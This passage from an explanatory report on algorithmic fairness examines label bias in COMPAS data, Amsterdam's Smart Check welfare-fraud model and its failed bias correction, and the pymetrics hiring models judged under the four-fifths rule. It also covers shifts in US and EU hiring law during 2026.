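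These are averages of worst cases, in which the errors fall wherever they do the most damage. The order is different in the example above, where the measured TPR gap is wrong by 30 points and the PPV gap by only about 7. In the worst case for a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on income data, 5% wrong labels and 5% of the population missing were enough to allow the largest possible gap.

An auditor can narrow these ranges by assuming, for example, that the records contain no false positives. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time, to make clear which ones produce the result.

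### Rearrest and reoffending

The label in the COMPAS dispute was also imperfect, because the data record new arrests rather than new crimes. A positive prediction is again a higher-risk rating, which burdens the person rated.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how the results would change if the police had missed some white reoffenders. They assumed that there were no false arrests and, for simplicity, that the records for Black defendants were complete. In one case, they supposed that both groups really reoffended at the same rate. For this to be true in ProPublica's data, about 296 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would have to have reoffended.

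Equal reoffending rates wouldn't have removed the gaps in error rates. By Fogliato and colleagues' formulas, the true white FPR would be between 4% and 29%, depending on which defendants were the hidden reoffenders, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The white false-negative rate would be between 37% and 60%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. If hidden reoffenders were as likely as arrested ones to have a higher-risk rating, the white FPR would be 16% and the white PPV 77%. The Black PPV was 63%, so COMPAS would then fail predictive parity too.

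Northpointe's defence is even more sensitive to missing arrests. COMPAS would fail a standard calibration test if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being arrested. Label errors can also make a fair score look unfair. A score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overstate the risk of white offenders, but it would pass the same test if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest in a particular pattern.

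### Is the lost accuracy real?

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that fairness constraints on COMPAS may have no downside for society. Constraints can make a model agree less with arrest data. But the paper argues that if arrests are racially biased, the constrained model may be no worse at predicting crime, and could even be better.

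The paper first uses three causal inference methods to compare Black people with otherwise similar people, and estimates that being Black raised the COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. It reports controlling for criminal history, but its table of variables contains no count of previous offences, so part of this difference may reflect people's records.

Next, they trained a simple model to reproduce COMPAS's ratings. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk by COMPAS, and 2.66 times as likely to be rated high risk by the model. They conclude that common models amplify bias. The experiment shows that a model can exaggerate a disparity in its training data, but it doesn't show that COMPAS exaggerated a disparity in arrests.

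Finally, they trained versions with fairness constraints and checked them against actual rearrests. The last column below is calculated from their counts for 1,244 people. Each constrained version is compared with its own unconstrained model.

| Model | Agreement with COMPAS, Black / others | Correct about rearrest, Black / others |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 76.0% / 81.9% | 72.6% / 75.8% |
| Demographic parity | 52.5% / 78.2% | 59.4% / 72.4% |
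| Unconstrained | 73.8% / 80.4% | 74.6% / 78.5% |
| Equalized odds | 69.2% / 81.7% | 74.2% / 77.5% |

The equalized-odds version predicted rearrest almost as accurately as the unconstrained one, which supports their conclusion without any argument about biased arrests. But it was also more lenient, giving a high-risk rating to 102 fewer people who were not rearrested and a low-risk rating to 110 more people who were. A court that considers one of these errors worse than the other wouldn't treat the two changes as offsetting each other.

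That version also did not equalize the error rates for rearrest. Its TPR was 49% for Black people and 28% for others, and its FPRs were 7.5% and 2.7%. The training data used COMPAS's own ratings as the outcome, so the constraint applied to errors in reproducing those ratings.

The demographic-parity version lost much more accuracy because it rated about 98% of both groups low risk. It rated 204 more Black people low risk than the unconstrained model did. Of these, 143 had a new arrest and 61 didn't. For this change not to reduce accuracy in predicting reoffending, at least 41 of the 143 (29%) would have to be innocent of any new offence, and more if any of the 61 had reoffended without being caught.

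Most of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's evidence doesn't address whether the arrests were mistaken. They cite research showing that the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour. That would mean the data miss more white offenders, but not that the Black people with new arrests were innocent. Some of their evidence, such as a comparison of arrests and convictions for violent crime, does suggest that the police stop or arrest Black people on weaker grounds. But that comparison uses national figures for arrests in 2015 and convictions in 2006, so it can't show how many arrests were mistaken.

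The type of crime matters too. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey data in which Black people were about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. They think courts mainly want to predict violent crime, though, and Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this, but they accept that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little.

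They are right that predicting rearrest accurately isn't the same as predicting crime accurately. But equalized odds can't correct the label, because it compares predictions with that label. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, but it would match the true rates of reoffending only if those rates were equal across groups. Their argument is stronger for an earlier mortgage study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, in which the recorded outcome was whether lenders had approved an application. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and reduced accuracy by about 3 points. The lower accuracy meant only that predictions matched lenders' past decisions less often, although the data can't show whether the extra borrowers would have repaid.

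Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also suggest that drug arrests may be too racially skewed to use at all in predicting reoffending. The evidence supports this suggestion better than it supports their claim about fairness constraints. The suggestion is also closer to the hospital remedy, which changed the outcome the model predicted.

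## Amsterdam's welfare check and the choice of measure

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing a model to screen welfare applications. To make the model fair, the city consulted outside experts, wrote a handbook on fairness, tested the model for bias and tried to correct the bias it found. When the model screened real applicants in 2023, it was still biased, but mostly against the groups it had favored in the first tests.

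*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that governments use. Most of the evidence on Amsterdam comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organization that obtained the model's code through a public records request and published its analysis in 2025. The city couldn't legally share data about individuals, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

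The model, called Smart Check, predicted which applications needed further investigation. A positive prediction is a flag, which burdens applicants because investigators can demand bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The model's 15 features included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, on a Dutch government website, one employee then checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision.

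The recorded outcome was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

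### An equal share of wrongful investigations

The city chose to equalize this quantity across groups:

share wrongly flagged = false positives / everyone in the group

Unlike the false-positive rate, this divides by the whole group, so the two are related by

share wrongly flagged = (1 − base rate) × FPR

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It chose not to compare the share of flags that were wrong because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

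The choice matches one branch of a decision tree in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022). The tree comes from Aequitas, a University of Chicago toolkit. For models that can hurt people, the measure that developers should compare depends on whose treatment worries them most. It is the false-positive rate if they worry most about people who did nothing wrong, the share of flags that are wrong if they worry most about people the model flagged, and the share of all people wrongly flagged if they worry about everyone. Equalized odds isn't in the tree. The handbook describes it correctly in words but gives the formula for positive predictive value, so a developer who relied on the formula would be testing for predictive parity.

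The city's measure is odd because its denominator includes people who did need investigating. In the two-group example at the start of the report, an FPR of 20% in both groups meant needless investigations for 10% of one group and 16% of the other. To bring both shares to 10%, the model would need an FPR of 20% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. It would then satisfy the city's measure even though innocent people in the group with the higher base rate would face a greater risk of investigation.

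This is harder to defend when the base rates come from subjective labels. The handbook's tree includes a question about whether developers trust their labels, and suggests counterfactual fairness if they don't. But the handbook also says the labels in most datasets are trustworthy, which was an optimistic assumption for this dataset.

### The first model's figures

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model. The last two rows of the table are derived from them.

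| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| FPR | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% | – |
| TPR (derived) | 44% | 59% | Open to argument |

For Dutch applicants, the steps are:

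correctly flagged = 34.58% − 13.70% = 20.88% of the group

not investigation-worthy = 13.70% / 25.86% = 52.98% of the group

base rate = 100% − 52.98% = 47.02%

TPR = 20.88% / 47.02% = 44.4%

The same steps for non-Dutch applicants give 35.36%, 40.29%, 59.71% and 59.2%.

The model was far from equalized odds, with gaps of 18 percentage points in the FPR and 15 in the TPR. The problem looked smaller by the city's own measure, which covered all applicants and showed that non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Among people who didn't need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The figures differ because only 40% of the non-Dutch group didn't need investigating, compared with 53% of the Dutch group.

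A Dutch applicant could still complain that, among the people the model flagged, the Dutch were more likely to have been flagged wrongly. COMPAS produced the same pattern, also because the base rates differed between groups.

It is less obvious who loses from the TPR gap. If an investigation is only a burden, the gap favored Dutch applicants with serious errors, because the model missed more of them. But the city also wanted to catch errors early so that people wouldn't have to repay benefits later, and it projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. On that view, applicants were worse off when the model missed their errors.

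The derived base rates are close to those in the training data and far higher than is plausible for all applicants, so the table probably describes people whom caseworkers already had some reason to suspect.

That selection might have caused the bias. When the city tested its caseworkers, they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, the reverse of the model's pattern. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 applicants and 45 serious errors, all of which the caseworkers find. They investigate 100 Dutch applicants but only 75 non-Dutch ones, because they suspect Dutch applicants more readily. The records then show errors in 45% of Dutch cases and 60% of non-Dutch cases, although errors are equally common in the two groups. A model trained on those records would learn to treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk. The published figures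 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to fix the bias by weighting some training cases more than others. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among the other applicants.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and that 45 of the Western applicants and 55 of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. A common way to choose the weights is to make the base rate 50% in both groups:

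| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50/45 = 1.11 | 50/55 = 0.91 |
| Non-Western | 50/55 = 0.91 | 50/45 = 1.11 |

Nationality and the outcome are no longer linked in the weighted data, so features that act as proxies for nationality are less useful for predicting the outcome.

On the test data, the original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. After reweighting, it wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. The gap in false-positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also narrowed.

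But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. The first model's figures show how this can happen. Suppose reweighting lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, matching the Dutch, and lowered their TPR from 59% to 52%. The share of their flags that were wrong would be

13.70 / (13.70 + 0.597 × 52) = 30.6%

For Dutch applicants it would still be 39.6%, so the gap would widen from 6 points to 9. The non-Dutch FPR would be 34%, still 8 points above the Dutch FPR, even though the model would now meet the city's criterion exactly.

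The theorems from the COMPAS dispute rule out closing every gap at once, but several can shrink together. In the example just given, the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR narrow, and only the gap in predictive values widens. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed and compares them to a game of whack-a-mole.

The original model already had a higher FPR for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting increased the difference. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children.

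Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model biased against women with a migration background, or against such women in particular postcodes. The totals the city gave Lighthouse Reports cover one attribute at a time, so they can't show whether this happened.

### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the original model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The reweighted model also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

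Accounts of the model's accuracy differ. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for the city's research, says the final evaluation found that the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The summary calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

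Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council accepted the decision the following April.

This decision was reasonable because the model had failed its own test, but it didn't remove the bias. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had objected to the model from the start, and not only because of bias. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so profiling every applicant was disproportionate.

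### Outcomes for people nobody investigated

When the model flags somebody, an investigation shows whether the flag was justified, but usually nobody investigates the people it doesn't flag. This is the selective labels problem, where a decision determines which outcomes end up in the data. The hospital's algorithm had the wrong target, whereas here the target may be fine but its value is missing for most people.

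Suppose a model screens 10,000 applications and flags 1,000, of which 600 turn out to need investigating. The measures depend on how many of the other 9,000 contain undetected serious errors.

| Errors among the unflagged | TPR | FPR | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.3% | 40% | 4% |
| 3% | 69% | 4.4% | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7% | 40% | 4% |

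The TPR could be almost anything, so a large gap between groups could go unnoticed, as with unrecorded need for care. The FPR hardly changes, because the 400 false positives are known and most of the other applicants have done nothing wrong in every row. The last two columns don't depend on the unflagged applicants.

This is a good argument for the city's measure. The City of Amsterdam handbook makes part of it, recommending the share wrongly flagged as the measure when developers lack reliable figures for the other cells of the table. Equal opportunity would have been a poor choice here even if the city had cared mainly about missed errors.

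The same caution applies to the TPRs of 44% and 59% derived above. If they describe past investigations, they measure the share of errors already found by caseworkers that the model would also have flagged, not the share of all errors it would find.

The pilot didn't supply the missing outcomes. Employees could still send an unflagged application for investigation, so some missed errors may have come to light, but only where somebody was suspicious. How closely people looked at the applications is unclear. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving nothing to compare it with.

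Another Amsterdam project shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. In *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, four City of Amsterdam data scientists tested a model that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They divided one group's FPR by another's and measured how far the result was from 1. The average distance was 0.40 when they tested the model on the most recent cases, and 0.16 when they tested it on cases set aside at random from both old and new ones.

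The recent cases had all begun with a report from a citizen, while some of the older ones had begun in other ways. Limiting the mixed data to cases that began with a report raised the distance to 0.31, so the reports seemed to be responsible. The data scientists concluded that the city should keep opening some cases without a report, and then used the mixed data for the rest of their analysis. Their favourable results therefore indicate the model's fairness only if future cases resemble that mixture.

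### Why the correction didn't last

The choice of measure, a change in the applicants and a badly set threshold could each have contributed to Smart Check's failure. There is enough evidence to assess only some of these explanations.

The choice of measure explains why the model could pass the city's test and still have large gaps in predictive values. It can't explain the reversal, because Dutch applicants were worse off in the pilot on the measure the city had equalized. Switching to the FPR wouldn't have made much difference either. If 3% of one group and 5% of another need investigating, the share of the group wrongly flagged is 97% of the FPR in the first group and 95% in the second, so the two measures are almost the same. They differed substantially in the first model's figures only because about half of the people in that data had a positive label.

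The threshold probably explains why the model flagged too many people. The training data had a base rate of about 50%, so a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If the base rate among real applicants was 5% and nothing else differed, the true odds at that score would be

1.27 × (0.05/0.95) = 0.067

That is a risk of about 6%. To flag only people with a risk above 50%, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.95. Lighthouse Reports also thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

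A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrongful flags, but it might not have removed the bias. The gap between two groups could have shrunk, grown or changed direction, depending on how their scores were distributed. The city could have checked this without new investigations, because everyone above a higher threshold was also above the 0.56 it used, so their outcomes were already in the pilot data. The totals it shared cover only the 0.56 threshold.

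The most natural explanation for the reversal is a change in the applicants. The pre-pilot test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. Reweighting alone can't explain the reversal, because in the earlier data it left men just as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, yet the same reweighted model was biased against women in the pilot. The people judging the cases may also have applied different standards, since experts in the pre-pilot test rechecked flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants, while the pilot involved real investigations.

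The reweighting may also have worked less well than it appeared to. The pre-pilot rechecks covered people whom the original model had flagged, and a reweighted model flags some people the original didn't. Unless the city rechecked those people too, it had to rely on less certain outcomes for them. Lighthouse Reports adds that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own results when it reran parts of the analysis.

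The reversal could also be due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 44 of the women and 36 of the men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, as in the actual pilot. But the 95% confidence interval would have run from 20% less likely to 88% more likely. The real numbers of wrongful flags may have been larger, which would make the result more certain. If they were this small, the reversal could be mostly noise, and so could some of the bias in the first test, which would fit the final evaluation's inconclusive result.

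The city would have needed reliable outcomes for a random sample of applications in both periods to distinguish a change in the applicants from the other explanations. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an advisory report by the Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit on a similar model in Rotterdam, recommends combining algorithmic selection with random samples and cases chosen by experts. This mix also prevents a model from learning only from people it has already selected.

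Random sampling can harm applicants when investigations are burdensome. In the example with 10,000 applications, suppose the city investigated 300 unflagged people and found serious errors in nine of their applications. The estimated TPR would be 69%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, and the city would have investigated 291 people without finding serious errors. It would need a similar sample from every group it wanted to compare. Checking the applications on paper, without consequences for the applicants, would do less harm but might miss errors that only a full investigation would find.

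## Automated hiring without outcome data

Amsterdam's investigators at least found out whether the applications they opened had deserved a closer look. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million job applications. They didn't know how any of the applicants would have performed, so they had to look for discrimination without a true-positive rate.

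Between December 2018 and December 2022, 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, and one company, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended every applicant who scored above 0.5, which was 58% of applicants at the average position. A recommendation is the positive prediction, and it benefits the applicant because employers with thousands of applications rarely consider anyone else.

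In hiring, the true-positive rate (TPR) would be the share of applicants capable of doing the job well whom the model recommends. Employers never learn how the people they reject would have performed, and the pymetrics data don't include the performance of the people they hired either. In the Amsterdam case, outcomes were missing mostly for unflagged applicants, but here they are missing for everyone, so all four cells of the confusion matrix are empty.

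An auditor could instead use the training label and measure the share of current employees whom the model recommends. This would measure resemblance to the existing workforce, as with the biographies, where a true positive was someone who already had the job title. A model could recommend current Black and white employees at equal rates and still reject good applicants who play the games differently from anyone the company has hired.

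### The four-fifths rule

Bommasani and colleagues used a test from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. It compares selection rates, so it needs no outcomes:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

A position has an "adverse impact" on a group if this ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The first condition gives the four-fifths rule its name. For the second, Bommasani and colleagues required a value of at least 1.96 for

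z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 white applicants (60%) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44%). The impact ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.04, so the position has an adverse impact. With half as many applicants of each race and the same rates, z would be 1.44 and the position would pass.

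The four-fifths rule is a relaxed version of demographic parity, and a model can fail it while satisfying equalized odds. The model in the two-group example at the start of the report would fail the rule because its selection rates, 50% and 32%, have a ratio of 0.64. Like demographic parity, the rule can't detect an employer that chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in another.

The four-fifths rule is lenient when most applicants are recommended. If a model recommends 95% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, although Black applicants are four times as likely not to be recommended.

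### Pooled data and separate positions

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all the company's applications and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but argue that pooling is the wrong test because the guidelines are about individual jobs. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled rates for men and women could still match.

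| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to them | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The 10.6% figure is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on race, after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, it would be 17.6% (136 positions).

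These positions account for a disproportionate share of Black applicants' applications, partly because a gap is easier to detect when many people apply. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications that Black applicants submitted to these positions. This is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points in the pooled data.

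Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering still fell below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. There was little adverse impact by gender alone. When Bommasani and colleagues combined race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with an adverse impact on their group. Those figures are higher than the one for all Black applicants partly because combining race and gender creates more groups, and the test compares each group with the most selected one.

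Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues think the true number of affected applicants is higher. The percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't.

The company tried to remove such gaps before using its models, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. The study doesn't establish why gaps appeared anyway. The applicants may have differed from the people in the test data, and a similar difference could plausibly explain what went wrong in Amsterdam.

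Pooling can hide a TPR gap in the same way. Suppose we did know who was qualified, and 400 qualified Black applicants and 400 qualified white applicants applied for two jobs:

| Qualified applicants recommended | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 225 of 300 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Job 2 | 45 of 100 (45%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Both jobs | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 270 of 400 (67.5%) |

The TPR is 15 points lower for Black applicants in each job, but the pooled gap is zero because most of them applied for the job whose model has the higher TPRs. Pooling can also create a gap. If each model had the same TPR for both races, 90% for job 1 and 60% for job 2, the pooled TPRs would be 82.5% for Black applicants and 67.5% for white applicants. An auditor has to check for these errors, which come from combining different decisions, as well as for gaps in overlapping groups that are hidden by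 combining different people.

### Rejection by every model

Most people in the data applied only once, but more than 500,000 applied to several positions. Bommasani and colleagues measured how often the models rejected the same person from every position they applied to, which they call systemic rejection. It happened to 10% of people with four applications and 4% of people with ten.

The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position independently rejected that share of applicants, the chance of four rejections in a row would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%, and the chance of ten would be about 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the actual rejection rates of the positions people applied to. Systemic rejection was still more common than independent decisions would produce, for every number of applications. The 4% figure is less certain than the overall pattern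 because it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications.

Some of the overlap occurred because different employers shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two employers using the same model could get the same score twice. This was rare, though. Pymetrics also kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so models that weighted the results similarly would reach similar decisions. This is probably a more common reason for the overlap.

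For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of systemic rejection in that study was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess systemic rejection in their own data may come from the use of a single vendor.

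The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Two good recruiters working separately would still tend to reject the same weak candidates, so even without a shared vendor, their rejections would overlap more than if they were statistically independent. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this limits what they can conclude about systemic rejection.

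The researchers also ran a simulation to find out whether applying more widely would help. For each of 939 people, they obtained the decisions that 495 models would have made. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models. But people don't apply for every kind of job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Only 19 people in the real data made 20 or more applications through pymetrics, although they may have applied elsewhere too.

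Group rates for a single system cannot show whether the same applicants are rejected by every employer. Suppose 100 qualified Black applicants and 100 qualified white applicants all apply to the same two employers, and each employer recommends 50 from each group. Every TPR is 50%, so neither employer has a gap. If the two employers' decisions are independent, about 25 applicants of each race get no recommendation from either employer. If the decisions are identical, 50 of each race get none. The decisions could also be independent for white applicants and identical for Black applicants, which would shut out about twice as many Black applicants as white ones while both employers still had a TPR gap of zero. The harm depends on how the two sets of decisions overlap, and an auditor can measure that only by tracking the same applicants across employers.

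### Shared models and the number of jobs

The philosopher Brian Hedden, who made the coin argument, and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan doubt that sharing a model makes exclusion worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, so is the number of people left without a job.

Suppose two firms have one job each and both rank three candidates in the order A, B, C. The first firm hires A, so the second hires B, and C is left without a job. If the firms ranked the candidates differently, one person would still be left without a job, though it might not be C. In the example with 50 recommendations from each employer, identical models seem to shut out more people only because the example counts every recommendation as an opportunity, regardless of how many jobs there are.

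Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared model is more likely to exclude a whole racial group. They conclude that it depends on the models. If every available model ranks some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group will lose out. If no model is that biased, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture of models still could. They concede that several independent models may together pick better candidates than one model of the same quality, unless someone combines them into a single, more accurate one.

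Their argument about the number of jobs is convincing, but it doesn't settle who goes without one. They study firms that rank all applicants and hire from the top, whereas pymetrics applied a fixed cutoff. At an average of 2,404 applications per position, a 58% recommendation rate leaves the employer about 1,400 people to choose from, so it can probably fill its vacancies without looking below the cutoff. The same people may then be rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment damages people's finances, health and later job prospects, so concentrating rejections on a few people may do more harm than spreading them out.

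Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings would change over time. They regard a system that can't respond to applicants' efforts as a caricature. Pymetrics came fairly close to that caricature, because applicants had to wait 330 days to replay the games, even if they had improved in the meantime.

### Hiring law in late 2026

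Title VII of the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers neutral-looking practices that have a disparate impact on a protected group. Agencies have used the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate, to decide which practices deserve scrutiny. A ratio below four-fifths doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job.

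In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further in June, telling the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Uniform Guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of the law. According to Mondaq, the opinion would treat selection tests as job-related unless they had "no plausible job-relatedness". Former agency leaders objected that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's disparate-impact rules as enforceable, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

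The EEOC planned to withdraw its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The proposal went to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have followed by early December. NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office had already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on July 31. In July the EEOC also voted to propose ending the annual reports in which large employers list their workers by race and sex. Greene (2026) describes the reports as a 60-year-old requirement in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Bommasani and colleagues had cited them as one of the few ways regulators can monitor employers.

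Title VII itself hasn't changed. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into it in 1991, and workers can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep checking their selection rates.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits report impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example seems to pool all of it. Similar pooling made the pymetrics models look acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require results for each position. They also cite research finding that the law has had little effect because employers decide for themselves whether it applies.

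The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies hiring systems as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management, but it doesn't prescribe the four-fifths rule or any other fairness measure. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

### Whether the tool works

A useless tool could pass all of these audits as fair. Narayanan considers this a basic fault in how people think about algorithmic fairness. In a 2023 textbook, Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who co-invented equalized odds, had already called fairness metrics "at best diagnostics". They think a gap can alert us to discrimination in the whole decision process, but developers should never make closing it the goal.

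Hiring software is one of Narayanan's main examples. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. One common assessment is a game that measures how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon, which has no obvious connection to most jobs. Journalists found that a video interview tool called Retorio gave the same person a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf.

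Narayanan has called such hiring tools "elaborate random number generators". A random number generator would pass the four-fifths rule, just as a coin toss satisfies equalized odds. Narayanan thinks it would still harm applicants, who have to perform for a machine that can't assess them.

In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure whether the models found good employees, and equal selection rates at every position wouldn't have shown this either. The vendor's own check found nothing wrong, and no audit of a single system can detect systemic rejection.

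A random number generator, though, wouldn't disadvantage Black applicants at 82 positions after a correction for chance, or reject the same people so often. The games must have measured something fairly stable about people, whether or not it was relevant to the job. Pymetrics screened around 100,000 applications for software developer jobs, and most of the positions in its main industries were white-collar, although Narayanan writes that employers rarely use such tools to hire software engineers and mostly use them for low-paid work such as retail and call centres.

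The study also shows that a diagnostic can be useful when an auditor applies it to the right unit. Simple selection rates, calculated for each position, revealed large disparities that the vendor's pooled figures had hidden. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must show that the test is job-related, which bears on the question Narayanan wants people to ask. An employer whose tool selects groups at equal rates doesn't have to show this, even if the tool is useless. If the Justice Department's view prevails, employers may not have to show it when the rates are unequal either.
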